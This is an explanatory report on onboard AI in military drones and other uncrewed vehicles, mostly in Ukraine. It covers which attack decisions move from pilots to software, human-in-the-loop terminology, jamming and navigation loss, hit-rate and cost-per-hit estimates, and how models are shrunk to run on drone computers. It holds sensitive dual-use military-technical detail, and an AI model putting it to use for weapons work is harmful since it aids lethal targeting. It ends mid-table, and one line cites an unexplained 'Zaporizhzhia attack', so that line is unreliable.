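# Onboard AI in drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and the shift from human to machine decisions

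## What an uncrewed vehicle decides and where a human comes in

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle, boat or submarine with nobody aboard. A person may steer it from a distance over a radio, satellite or fibre-optic link, its own software may steer it, or the two may share the work. Armed forces use such vehicles to watch the enemy, carry supplies, bring back the wounded and attack. The war in Ukraine has made the FPV ("first-person view") drone especially common. This is a small aircraft whose pilot flies it by watching live video from its front camera. Ukrainian companies built more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Ukraine's forces began buying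 drones with AI features that same year. They bought 10,000, while total drone production was about two million.

Onboard AI is a model (a program that has learned from examples) that runs on a computer inside the vehicle and interprets what the sensors pick up. The electronics that keep nearly every drone stable in the air do not count as onboard AI by themselves. The same model could run elsewhere. Ukraine's defence ministry, for example, streams drone video to a central platform where AI helps analysts decide which feeds to watch first, so the drones that film it need no AI. A computer at the operator's station could do similar work on the video it receives. Computers outside the vehicle can be more powerful. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (Azimi, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) tested a small vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, on questions about photographs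 of damaged bridges and frames from simulated drone video of power lines. An answer took about 2.76 seconds on a computer of the kind a drone can carry and 0.72 seconds on a server, excluding the time to send the image to the server. Without a connection, the drone cannot use the server.

An uncrewed vehicle can run AI onboard while people still make the decisions. The German firm Quantum Systems puts AI computers on its Vector reconnaissance drones to process images in flight, and company representatives told CSIS that people make the final decisions.

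### One attack flight, decision by decision

An attack flight involves at least five decisions: where to fly, what is in view, which of the objects in view matters, whether to attack it, and when to abort. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) divides the work into about ten tasks, from acquiring and tracking possible targets to detonation, but these five decisions are enough to show where people are no longer involved.

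The word "decides" is shorthand here for software computing an output that settles a question a person would otherwise have settled.

In a remotely steered drone, the pilot makes all five decisions. The pilot works the controls throughout, looks at the video, recognises a truck (or mistakes it for something else), picks it and flies into it. If the link drops, the attack normally fails because nothing else can steer the drone.

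With lock-on, software steers the drone for the last part of the flight. CSIS describes how this works in VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems. The pilot flies the drone to the area. If jamming (radio noise that drowns out the link) interferes, the pilot can switch on a mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through it. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and activates lock-on. The software then follows the target and steers toward it. The pilot can make small corrections while the link holds, and if the link fails, the drone continues toward the target.

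Some Ukrainian modules also recognise objects. The software in one module, ZIR, sorts what its camera picks up into classes such as infantry, trucks, tanks and civilian cars. This moves the second decision, what is in view, toward the machine. The pilot still makes the third decision only if they choose for themselves rather than accept whatever the software has marked.

A drone with target selection is launched with a description of a target, whereas the other two have a designated object or a pilot looking for one. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) calls this description a "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The drone strikes when its sensors detect something that fits the profile.

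The usual example of a weapon that selects its own target is the Israeli Harpy. Scharre's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* contrasts it with an ordinary homing missile, which nobody can recall after launch but which goes after a target that a person picked. The Harpy's crew sends it toward an area where they believe there are enemy radars. It flies over that area and dives on a radar that meets its criteria, and the crew do not know in advance which one that will be. Such a weapon does not need AI, and as the ICRC points out, even a mine fits the description.

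| Decision | Remotely steered | With lock-on | With target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to fly | Pilot, all the way | Pilot, then software for the last stretch | A human sets the area; software flies the search and the approach |
| What is in view | Pilot, from live video | Pilot, sometimes with software marking objects | Software |
| Which object matters | Pilot | Pilot | Software, by comparing objects with a profile |
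| Whether to attack | Pilot | Pilot, by activating lock-on | A human decides to launch; a match with the profile triggers the strike |
| When to abort | Pilot, while the link holds | Pilot, while the link holds | A supervisor, if the weapon has a link; otherwise nobody |

The first two columns have the same entry in the bottom row, but the drones they describe behave very differently when they lose their link. The pilot chose the target in both cases. Losing the link usually stops an attack by a remotely steered drone, but a locked-on drone attacks anyway.

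People disagree about how to describe the fourth row. The ICRC objects to saying that a weapon makes a "decision", arguing that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. This is true of the Harpy too, but its crew make a much less specific decision than an FPV pilot does. They decide to attack a certain kind of radar in a certain area, and the sensor match determines which radar is attacked, when and where.

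Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone, which has struck Russian oil refineries, and an FPV drone with lock-on are both partly autonomous, but they have almost no automated decisions in common. Software takes over the FPV drone at the end of its flight, whereas CSIS found that the final approach of long-range drones like the Lyutyi is mainly manual. Planners usually give these long-range drones a route of more than 1,000 waypoints, and an onboard computer can fly parts of it by comparing camera images with stored satellite and terrain data. People also pick the target long before take-off. One operator described receiving a document of 15 to 20 pages that lays out the target and the mission minute by minute.

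Official definitions of autonomous weapons depend mostly on the third row, the decision about which object matters. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The ICRC uses a nearly identical definition and adds that "locking on" to pre-defined targets does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

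Even so, the two wordings have led to opposite classifications of the same kind of weapon. The American sensor fuzed weapon scatters small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each munition fires when it detects a hot object below. Scharre, who helped to shape the Pentagon's policy, classes it as semi-autonomous because the pilot chose that group of vehicles. The ICRC lists sensor-fused munitions among the autonomous weapons already in use. The disagreement is over whether choosing a group counts as choosing a target. Scharre concedes that the weapon would be selecting its own targets if a pilot dropped it blindly, with no particular vehicles in mind, so its hardware alone can't determine how it is classified.

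### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers, lawyers and campaigners mostly discuss these differences in terms of a "loop", a decision-making process that a machine carries out in whole or in part. Scharre and Horowitz give the standard meanings, and each has a household equivalent.

With a human in the loop, the machine does part of the job, then waits for the human. For example, a navigation app might propose a faster route but change nothing until the driver taps "accept". In a weapon, a human must approve each attack.

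With a human on the loop, the machine runs by itself while somebody watches and can step in. For example, adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a distance from the one in front, and the driver can brake at any time. With a weapon, a human can stop an attack but doesn't have to approve it.

When a human is out of the loop, nobody can step in once the machine has started. An airbag is a clearer example than the toaster Scharre and Horowitz use, because most toasters have a cancel button. If a weapon works this way, a human can neither approve nor stop an attack after launch.

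A remotely steered drone has a human in the loop, while the Harpy does not. The Patriot air-defence system has a wartime mode in which it fires at incoming missiles by itself, with its crew "on the loop", able to shut it down. Scharre warns that the crew may learn of a malfunction only after the system has fired at the wrong thing.

The lock-on drone is harder to classify because it can pass through all three conditions in a single flight. The pilot is in the loop when confirming the target, on the loop while the software steers and the link holds, and out of the loop when the link fails. CSIS describes Ukrainian practice as human-in-the-loop, referring to the choice of target, but also writes that a locked-on drone proceeds "without a human in the loop", referring to the final approach.

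Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks this ambiguity is a reason to give up the vocabulary (*The End of the Loop*, 2026). For example, a driver who sets the cruise control and holds the wheel is in the loop if "the loop" means the whole task of driving, but on the loop if it means only the control of speed and distance.

The military version is the uncrewed "loyal wingman" that the US Air Force is developing to fly with piloted fighters. The fighter pilot would call plays, as in American football, and the aircraft would carry them out. DiNapoli finds no agreement on how to classify the pilot's role, and cites a former NATO secretary general who considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. DiNapoli also objects that the labels set no minimum for how much a human has to contribute, so somebody who approves every attack without looking still formally counts as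 in the loop.

Scharre and Horowitz have a less drastic remedy: call nothing autonomous without naming the task. A mine and a toaster both run on simple switches with nobody in the loop, and what separates them is the job they do. A self-driving car is autonomous at driving and not at choosing where to go, if the passenger picks the destination. This seems the better course. The loop terms work tolerably well for a single decision, such as which object to attack, and go wrong when people apply them to a whole vehicle. (Formal scales of autonomy levels are another attempt at the same problem, with troubles of their own.)

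### Why "uncrewed" does not mean "autonomous"

A vehicle is uncrewed if nobody is aboard, and autonomous to the extent that people have handed decisions over to it. The two terms are easy to confuse. CSIS found that Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy and that its military uses "autonomous systems" and "unmanned systems" interchangeably.

On 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told Ukraine's arms makers that uncrewed ground vehicles and drones alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. In the speech, which his office published as *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace* (2026), he said that the Russian defenders surrendered and that Ukraine used no infantry and lost nobody. He did not explain how the vehicles and drones were controlled, or give a place or date. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* also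 noted that he had not specified the operation. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* rightly cautioned that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous", but supported this with a CSIS account of an older attack near the village of Lyptsi, which shows what such an operation can look like but does not establish how the later one worked.

Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions at Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024. The best account of the attack is the Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), but it draws on interviews with the brigade's officers, so it is one side's version.

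The brigade's commander gave the units a week to organise a drone-only assault. They set routes, checkpoints and communication channels and rehearsed three times. Around 30 drones took part, including ground vehicles with machine guns, ground vehicles that carried explosives to their targets, FPV drones and large copters that dropped munitions. Each drone had its own pilot. The pilots sat in different places and watched a shared video feed. The unit used no swarm technology (software that lets drones coordinate among themselves). Fewer than 100 soldiers worked on the operation, including pilots, planners, logisticians and support staff, or at most about three people per drone. The assault took an hour or two. One ground vehicle got stuck in the mud, and the unit later recovered it.

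CSIS describes the machines at Lyptsi as "manually (though remotely) operated", which puts the whole assault in the first column of the table. Infantry, not the machines, secured the position, moving in right after the ground vehicles had finished.

Another robot-only assault followed in the autumn of 2026. 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) ("The first assault in history using only robots") reported on 6 November that 28 ground vehicles with grenade launchers had attacked Russian positions in the Lyman area. They too were under remote control. Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) reported that Russian drones won the fight. By then there had been three robot-only "firsts" in the war in two years. The method of control is known for two of them, and neither was a first for autonomy.

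Mission counts need the same care, because they measure how often a machine went where a soldier would otherwise have gone, whether a pilot steered it throughout or it found its own way. Zelenskyy reported more than 22,000 ground-robot missions in the first three months of 2026, or over 7,000 a month. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 in August alone, including supply runs and evacuations as well as combat.

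Reported cases of a machine choosing its own target in Ukraine now include the Zaporizhzhia attack. CSIS concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, but it was describing the war around the end of 2024.

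## Why the computing is moving on board

A drone needs its own computer most when it loses its connection. In Ukraine, connections often fail for several unrelated reasons, and fixing one problem may do little for the others.

### Jammed links

Jamming works best against a drone that is close to its target. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 300 metres from a jammer near the target, and the jammer is as powerful as the pilot's transmitter. The jammer is 33 times closer, so its noise reaches the drone about 1,100 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. Real transmitters differ in power and antennas, but being close is a large advantage.

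According to CSIS, Russian units use portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, and larger installations to disrupt signals over much wider areas. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said Ukrainian jammers also frequently interfere with the country's own drones.

A drone flying at 20 metres per second crosses a 300-metre zone in 15 seconds, which is when the pilot has to aim. Lock-on can do the aiming if the pilot designates the target before the drone enters the zone. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, says software flies the drone alone for 100 to 1,000 metres.

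Hills and buildings can cut a drone's link to its pilot even without enemy interference, especially when the drone is far away and descending toward its target. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, citing Reuters, describes a pilot with the call sign Mex who hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. He said there was "absolutely no way" to reach it without AI guidance.

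### Lost satellite navigation

A drone can also lose track of its position. Signals from navigation satellites are faint by the time they reach the ground, so they are easy to drown out. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border, which takes about 24 minutes at 150 km/h.

Cameras offer two substitutes. The first is visual odometry, in which software tracks how features on the ground shift between successive images and calculates how far the drone has moved. Small errors at each step accumulate, so a drift of 1 percent would put a drone a kilometre off after 100 kilometres. The second, used by the long-range drones, is to compare the camera image with a stored map, which removes the accumulated error whenever the software finds a match.

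Skydio, an American drone maker, could at first use its version of visual odometry only below 30 metres, because the ground offers too few distinct features from higher up. CSIS reports that better software and more data raised the limit to 300 metres. In 2024 Shield AI's V-BAT, a reconnaissance aircraft, flew 95 kilometres into contested territory using software that estimates position without satellites. It found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. On that flight, onboard software had partly taken over the first of the five decisions, where to fly, but people still chose what to attack.

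Cameras also have weaknesses. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a Ukrainian test in which a V-BAT drone photographed a parked car and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which had to find the car by itself. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera, and the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before recovering.

### Delay

FPV pilots face signal delays of two to three seconds, according to CSIS. A truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering toward a place the truck has already left.

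Distance causes very little of this lag at FPV range, since a radio signal covers 20 kilometres in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Most of the lag must come from the equipment that encodes, relays and decodes the signal. Distance matters more when the signal goes through a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up. The video then takes about a quarter of a second to reach the pilot, and the command takes as long to return. Software on the drone avoids this round trip.

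The benefit is greatest against other aircraft. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software should beat a remote pilot at intercepting Russia's Shahed attack drones, which have begun to manoeuvre to avoid interceptors. Ukraine's LITAVR interceptor now uses such software. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* explains that the operator confirms the target by eye at up to two kilometres and presses a button, and the interceptor then flies to the target on its own. The operator can still control thrust and detonation.

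### At sea and underwater

With a good link, people can steer an uncrewed vehicle from far away, so distance alone does not force decisions on board. According to CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of a public event, Starlink satellite terminals solved the connection problem that had long held back uncrewed boats. Ukraine could then use remotely steered boats to attack Russian ships 300 to 400 kilometres away.

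Using Starlink makes the boats dependent on one satellite service. A Russian war correspondent has claimed that a new device along a highway in occupied territory cuts Ukrainian drones off from Starlink, and that each unit covers about 20 square kilometres. The state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta repeated the claim in June 2026, but it comes from the Russian side and concerns a device used on land, not at sea.

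Seawater absorbs the radio frequencies that carry video within a very short distance, so a submerged drone cannot send live video to its operator by radio. Sound travels much further, but it takes almost seven seconds to cover 10 kilometres and carries far too little data for live steering. An underwater drone therefore has to trail a cable, follow a preset plan or interpret its own sensors. The need for onboard computing is greatest underwater, yet CSIS listed sea and undersea vehicles among the challenges still ahead, citing their complexity and cost.

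### Too few trained pilots

The Kyiv Independent puts Russia's advantage in manpower at about three to one, so Ukraine cannot easily spare people for long training. FPV pilots control a drone's tilt, turn and thrust by hand, often in bad weather and in danger of attack. Frontline operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones have a success rate of only 10 to 15 percent, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent.

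CSIS found that training takes between 30 minutes and a day when a drone has autonomous features. Elsewhere in the study, that figure refers to learning the autonomous functions, which is a smaller task than learning to fly. A pilot who uses lock-on still has to fly the drone to the target area.

Lock-on also leaves the ratio of pilots to drones unchanged. Each pilot may hit more targets, and less skilled people may become useful pilots, but every drone still needs its own pilot for most of its flight. Saving more labor would require one person to supervise several vehicles.

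### How much guidance improves the hit rate

The best-known estimate, also from the CSIS study of March 2025, is that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so that one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine.

Bondar drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the hit rates. Their agreement is some evidence for those rates, but it is weaker evidence than a count of flights, and some of them sell the product.

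The saving in drones is probably the same estimate restated. If each drone has a 15 percent chance of hitting and the attempts are independent, eight drones have a 73 percent chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.85⁸), about the same as one drone with a 75 percent chance. The study also describes strikes as "three to four times" more likely to succeed, although going from 15 to 75 percent is a fivefold gain.

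The interviews do not control for who flew the drones or what they attacked. Better units may have received the modules first. Crews may have saved guided drones for large, clearly visible targets, which are easier to hit with any drone. Jamming also varies by sector and month. The results also depend on how success is defined. CSIS notes that guided drones tend to strike within a "reasonable impact radius", which may mean hitting a tank without destroying it.

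How much guidance improves the hit rate depends on which missions the baseline includes. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team from late 2024 to early 2025, reports in an essay for War on the Rocks that 43 percent of the team's sorties hit the intended target and detonated properly. The rate drops to between 20 and 30 percent if he includes missions that commanders requested but the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. A guided drone with a 75 percent success rate is less than twice as good as the 43 percent baseline but three times as good as a 25 percent baseline, although guidance would not prevent missions from being declined because of weather.

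Ukraine recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026). The defence minister put the number of FPV drones supplied that year at three million, according to UNN's *3 million FPV drones delivered to the Defense Forces in 2025* (2025). As another rough check, these totals for the whole force work out to about 27 hits per 100 drones.

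This isn't a true hit rate. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* notes that the hits include those by bomber drones, which can return and strike again, and many of the three million may not have flown by the end of the year. But if half of the three million had hit their targets 75 percent of the time and the rest 15 percent, Ukraine would have recorded 1.35 million hits from FPV drones alone. So either far fewer than half had working guidance, or drones with guidance hit much less than 75 percent of the time, or a great many drones stayed in storage.

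The size of the effect remains uncertain despite newer claims. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 percent, but he called the results preliminary. In the same article, Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in drones.

*Три хвилини на ціль* ("Three minutes per target") (Ukrinform, 2026) reports that in 2026 Ukraine's National Guard hit targets twice as often as before and destroyed targets more than four times as often. It does not attribute the increase to AI. Meanwhile, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), fibre-optic models rose from about a fifth of the drones the National Guard uses to 70 percent. Crediting onboard AI with the improvement would require first separating its effect from that of the switch to fibre-optic drones.

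Onboard guidance almost certainly helps, because it replaces the pilot at the point where the link most often fails, but a fivefold gain across a whole army is much less certain.

### The cost of a hit

The modules can be worth buying even if they raise the hit rate less than fivefold. If each drone has a probability *p* of hitting, a hit takes 1/*p* drones on average, so the cost per hit is the price of one drone divided by *p*. With illustrative prices, a $500 drone that hits 15 percent of the time costs about $3,330 per hit, while a $700 drone that hits 75 percent of the time costs about $930.

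The module stops paying when both drones cost the same per hit. Call the price of the plain drone *C*, the price of the module *m*, and the hit rates without and with it *p₀* and *p₁*. Then (*C* + *m*)/*p₁* = *C*/*p₀*, which gives

*m* = *C* × (*p₁*/*p₀* − 1).

In the example, *m* is $500 × 4, or $2,000. The answer depends heavily on how good the pilots already were. The table shows this for a $500 drone, a $200 module and a guided hit rate of 75 percent.

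| Hit rate without the module | Cost per hit without it | Cost per hit with it | Module price at which the saving disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (within CSIS's range for unguided drones) | $3,333 | $933 | $2,000 |
| 20% (the top of that range) | $2,500 | $933 | $1,375 |
| 43% (Jajcay's completed sorties) | $1,163 | $933 | $372 |
| 50% (the best skilled pilots in CSIS's interviews) | $1,000 | $933 | $250 |

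Actual modules cost less than $200. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100 according to CSIS, and about $70 according to the Kyiv Independent. On a $500 drone, a $70 module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate from 15 percent to just over 17 percent. The purchase would still make sense even if CSIS's estimate were far off.

Cost per hit leaves out the crew's time and the danger they are in, among other things, and it treats every target as equal. Chiu (2026), in *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*, reports a case in which the drone's price hardly mattered. Even at a 15 percent hit rate, the drones for such a kill would cost about $2,700 on average, and the main constraint is how many attempts the crew get before the helicopter leaves. The US Marine Corps has chosen two strike drones that cost far more than ordinary FPVs, and Small Wars Journal (2026)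 cites sustainment and logistics among the reasons price cannot be the only measure.

### Ways to keep the human connected

Armies can also protect the link. The most successful method in Ukraine is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam. At the CSIS event, Bondar called this a much simpler solution than AI, with a better connection than radio.

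*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, describes how Russia and Ukraine struggled with drones that used onboard machine learning in 2024 and early 2025 and expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. In one video from January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

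Ukrainian manufacturers claim ranges of 40 to 50 kilometres for fibre-optic drones, but the weight of the cable spool reduces the amount of explosive they can carry. Supply is also a problem. *Defense Ministry updates fiber-optic drone procurement* reports sharp swings in the price of key components. Army Technology reports that fibre-optic drones may miss as much as 80 percent of the time. If that is right, jamming accounts for only part of the low hit rate of ordinary drones, because a cable prevents jamming but the pilot may still be tired and the target may still move. The enemy can also shoot the drone down, and a Russian air-defence commander told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that his side uses guns and FPV drones against heavy fibre-optic copters. Most importantly, fibre-optic drones still need pilots, who are in short supply.

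A relay can carry a radio signal past hills and over longer distances. One Ukrainian design is a fixed-wing "mothership" that releases up to six FPV drones and relays their signals. The mothership extends the pilot's reach, but it can also be lost, and the last stretch of the link is still radio. CSIS found that relays are not always available or reliable at the front. Satellite terminals solve the distance problem, but the Kyiv Independent notes that they are not worth mounting on the cheaper one-way drones.

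Jam-resistant radios switch to other frequencies when the enemy blocks one. Skydio's older X2 drone used fixed frequencies and failed against Russian jamming, which damaged the company's reputation in Ukraine. The V-BAT, which costs about a million dollars and combines jam-resistant radios with onboard navigation, passed a test against seven jammers running at once. A better radio can keep a drone connected closer to a jammer, but it cannot send a signal through a hill, and few armies would put an expensive one on a $500 drone that flies once.

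### How many drones carry AI

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-equipped drones, equal to about 0.5 percent of that year's production. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the real number might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance, though it had published no target.

Whether Ukraine got there depends partly on what counts as AI. By autumn 2025 the Kyiv Independent called AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, by which it mostly meant lock-on. It said much of this was simple machine vision, comparable to the focus tracking in a good camera. Counting every such tracker will give a far larger total than counting only drones that recognise objects.

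Evidence from 2026 suggests that the use of onboard AI is growing rapidly, but it doesn't show what share of all drones use it. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale AI targeting to 2025 on FPV drones and 2026 on mid-range drones. Ukraine makes millions of FPV drones and tens of thousands of mid-range drones each year.

Official drone totals are growing too. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026) reports that first-half contracts were double those of a year earlier and that FPV drones made up the largest part. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts manufacturing capacity at more than eight million FPV drones a year. Neither figure separates drones with AI from those without.

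Ukraine's state purchasing agency delivered 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, about 12 percent of the three million FPV drones supplied that year. By April 2026, the military had received additional fibre-optic drones equal to more than 92 percent of that 374,000.

The clearest figure for AI use is for one model, the American-designed Hornet. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. That means over 5,000 AI-guided strikes in one quarter, more than half the number of AI-equipped drones in the whole 2024 purchase. Ukraine's FPV supply averaged 750,000 a quarter in 2025, so the Hornet remains a small part of the total. Its range is more than 200 kilometres, at least four times the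 longest distance manufacturers claim for a cable.

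## How models are made small enough to run on a vehicle

The largest AI models run on computers that fill data centres, while the guidance modules that CSIS examined in Ukraine are usually smaller than a bar of soap. Developers therefore have to shrink a model until it fits on the vehicle's computer and produces results in time. How much they have to shrink it depends on the vehicle's limits on weight, power, heat, memory and cost.

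### What a vehicle can carry

A drone with a heavier computer has to carry less battery, cargo or explosive. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small civil research drone whose computing and sensing package was reduced to about 80 grams. Bigger drones can carry heavier computers. *FlyPose* (2026), a system that recognises people's postures from the air, flew on a quadrotor with a maximum take-off weight of 35 kilograms, which had room for a complete developer kit.

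Both drones used Jetson modules, small computers that the American chip company NVIDIA makes. Wing's delivery drones carry them too, according to NVIDIA (2026), and so do Zipline's. Quantum Systems' Vector reconnaissance drones use them in Ukraine, and investigators have found them in the wreckage of attack drones.

Most modules in the current Orin generation draw between 7 and 60 watts, depending on the module and its power setting. The choice of AI model determines how many images a module can process with a given amount of battery energy. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) ran several detectors (models that find objects in an image and draw a box around each) on an Orin NX module limited to 10 watts. One detector needed 22.9 milliseconds and 0.23 joules per image, and another needed 86.6 milliseconds and 0.87 joules. The review calculated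 these energies from the power limit, so actual consumption may be lower.

Almost all of this electricity turns into heat, and a chip that gets too hot slows itself down. In *Computing on the Fly*, a report from a workshop on civil drones, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) warn that heat and automatic changes in voltage and clock speed make response times uneven just when a drone has the least margin for error. They add that learned models rarely come with a guaranteed worst-case response time. A model that answers in 20 milliseconds on average may occasionally take much longer, and it is impossible to tell from the average how often this happens.

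Price has become a tighter limit in 2026. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* reported in July that Nvidia had raised prices across the whole range without changing the hardware. The likely cause is the cost of memory chips, which data centres are buying up. Rob Callaghan, whose company Connect Tech builds computers around these modules, cites a forecast that memory prices would rise by 50 to 55 percent in one quarter. Nvidia is also phasing out some older modules. CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) lists four families that use an older type of memory.

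The increase matters for cheap drones. It raised the price of the 8 GB Orin Nano from $299 to $399. By the break-even formula, a module that raises a $500 drone's hit rate from 43 to 75 percent pays for itself only if it costs less than $372. The Orin Nano is now above that limit, even without a camera and a circuit board to plug it into. It still pays for itself with less skilled pilots, but a $70 module that does the job is a better bargain, so mass-produced FPV drones use much cheaper chips.

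### The arithmetic of memory and speed

A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted. The memory they take up is easy to calculate, since a byte has 8 bits:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs 14 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. A detector with 10 million parameters needs 10 MB at 8 bits, 1/350 as much as the 4-bit language model.

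The formula gives a minimum, because the computer's memory also has to hold the operating system, the camera images and the model's intermediate results. *GRaD-Nav++* (2025), a navigation system that ran on an Orin Nano in flight, has about 150 million parameters. They would take up 0.6 GB even at 32 bits each, but the computer used about 6 GB of memory.

Speed has a similar limit. A language model or vision-language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read essentially all the parameters from memory. It therefore cannot write faster than

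tokens per second = memory bandwidth / model size

where the bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read per second. With 100 GB/s and a 3.5 GB model, the ceiling is about 29 tokens per second. The same model at 16 bits could manage only 7.

The table applies this to several modules. The Orin specifications come from NVIDIA, the T5000's from Callaghan, and the upcoming Orin Nano 2's from ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces Jetson Orin Nano 2*. The table gives prices before and after the increase, for orders of at least 1,000 modules.

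| Module | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Price | Ceiling for a 3.5 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano 8GB | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W | $299 → $399 | 29 tokens/s |
| Orin NX 16GB | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 10–40 W | $599 → $999 | 29 tokens/s |
| AGX Orin 64GB | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W | $1,599 → $2,999 | 59 tokens/s |
| T5000 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | up to 140 W | $2,999 → $4,999 | 78 tokens/s |
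| Orin Nano 2 (due in the first half of 2027) | 8 GB | 120 GB/s | 15–40 W | not announced | 34 tokens/s |

The Orin NX costs two and a half times as much as the Orin Nano, but the two have the same memory bandwidth, which limits models to the same maximum speed on both. The NX does have room for a larger model and more computing power for processing images.

Real systems run well below the maximum speed their memory allows. On an Orin NX, Wu and colleagues measured about 9 tokens per second for a model with 7 billion parameters, 16 for one with 4 billion and 31 for one with 2 billion. If each parameter takes 4 bits, as is usual with the compression method they used, all three models reach a little under a third of that maximum. Before the team optimised the software, the largest model generated about one token per second on the same hardware.

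NVIDIA claims that the Orin Nano 2 will double the performance of its predecessor, but its bandwidth is only 18 percent higher, which barely raises its performance limit. ServeTheHome reports that the gain comes from running closer to that limit. If current modules run at a third of their limit, there is room to double their performance.

### Quantisation: fewer bits per number

Quantisation shrinks a trained model by storing its parameters with fewer bits. Each parameter usually has 32 or 16 bits after training. To reduce this to 8, the software finds the range that a group of parameters covers, divides it into 256 levels and rounds each parameter to the nearest level. If the range runs from −1 to 1, a parameter of 0.300 becomes 0.302. With 4 bits there are only 16 levels, and the same parameter becomes 0.333.

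The intermediate results need rounding too, and their range depends on what the camera sees. Developers usually calibrate the model by running it on sample images to estimate that range. If the samples don't resemble what the drone will film, the estimate can be poor and the errors larger.

In *Efficient Edge Deployment of Quantized YOLOv4-Tiny for Aerial Emergency Object Detection* (2025), converting a detector for aerial photographs of emergencies from 32 bits to 8 shrank it from 22.5 MB to 6.4 MB, close to the 5.6 MB that the formula predicts.

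The effect on speed and accuracy is less predictable. Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, using a small detector, YOLO26s, on an Orin Nano. They trained the detector separately on mangoes, blueberries, strawberries and apples, then ran each version at several precisions. The timings are also relevant to detecting military vehicles, because a detector of a given size takes nearly the same time whatever is in the picture. Accuracy here is a score between 0 and 1 that rises as the detector finds more of the objects, gives fewer false alarms and places its boxes more exactly.

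| Version | Time for the model | Energy per image | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary software | 29 ms | 0.48–0.49 J | (baseline) |
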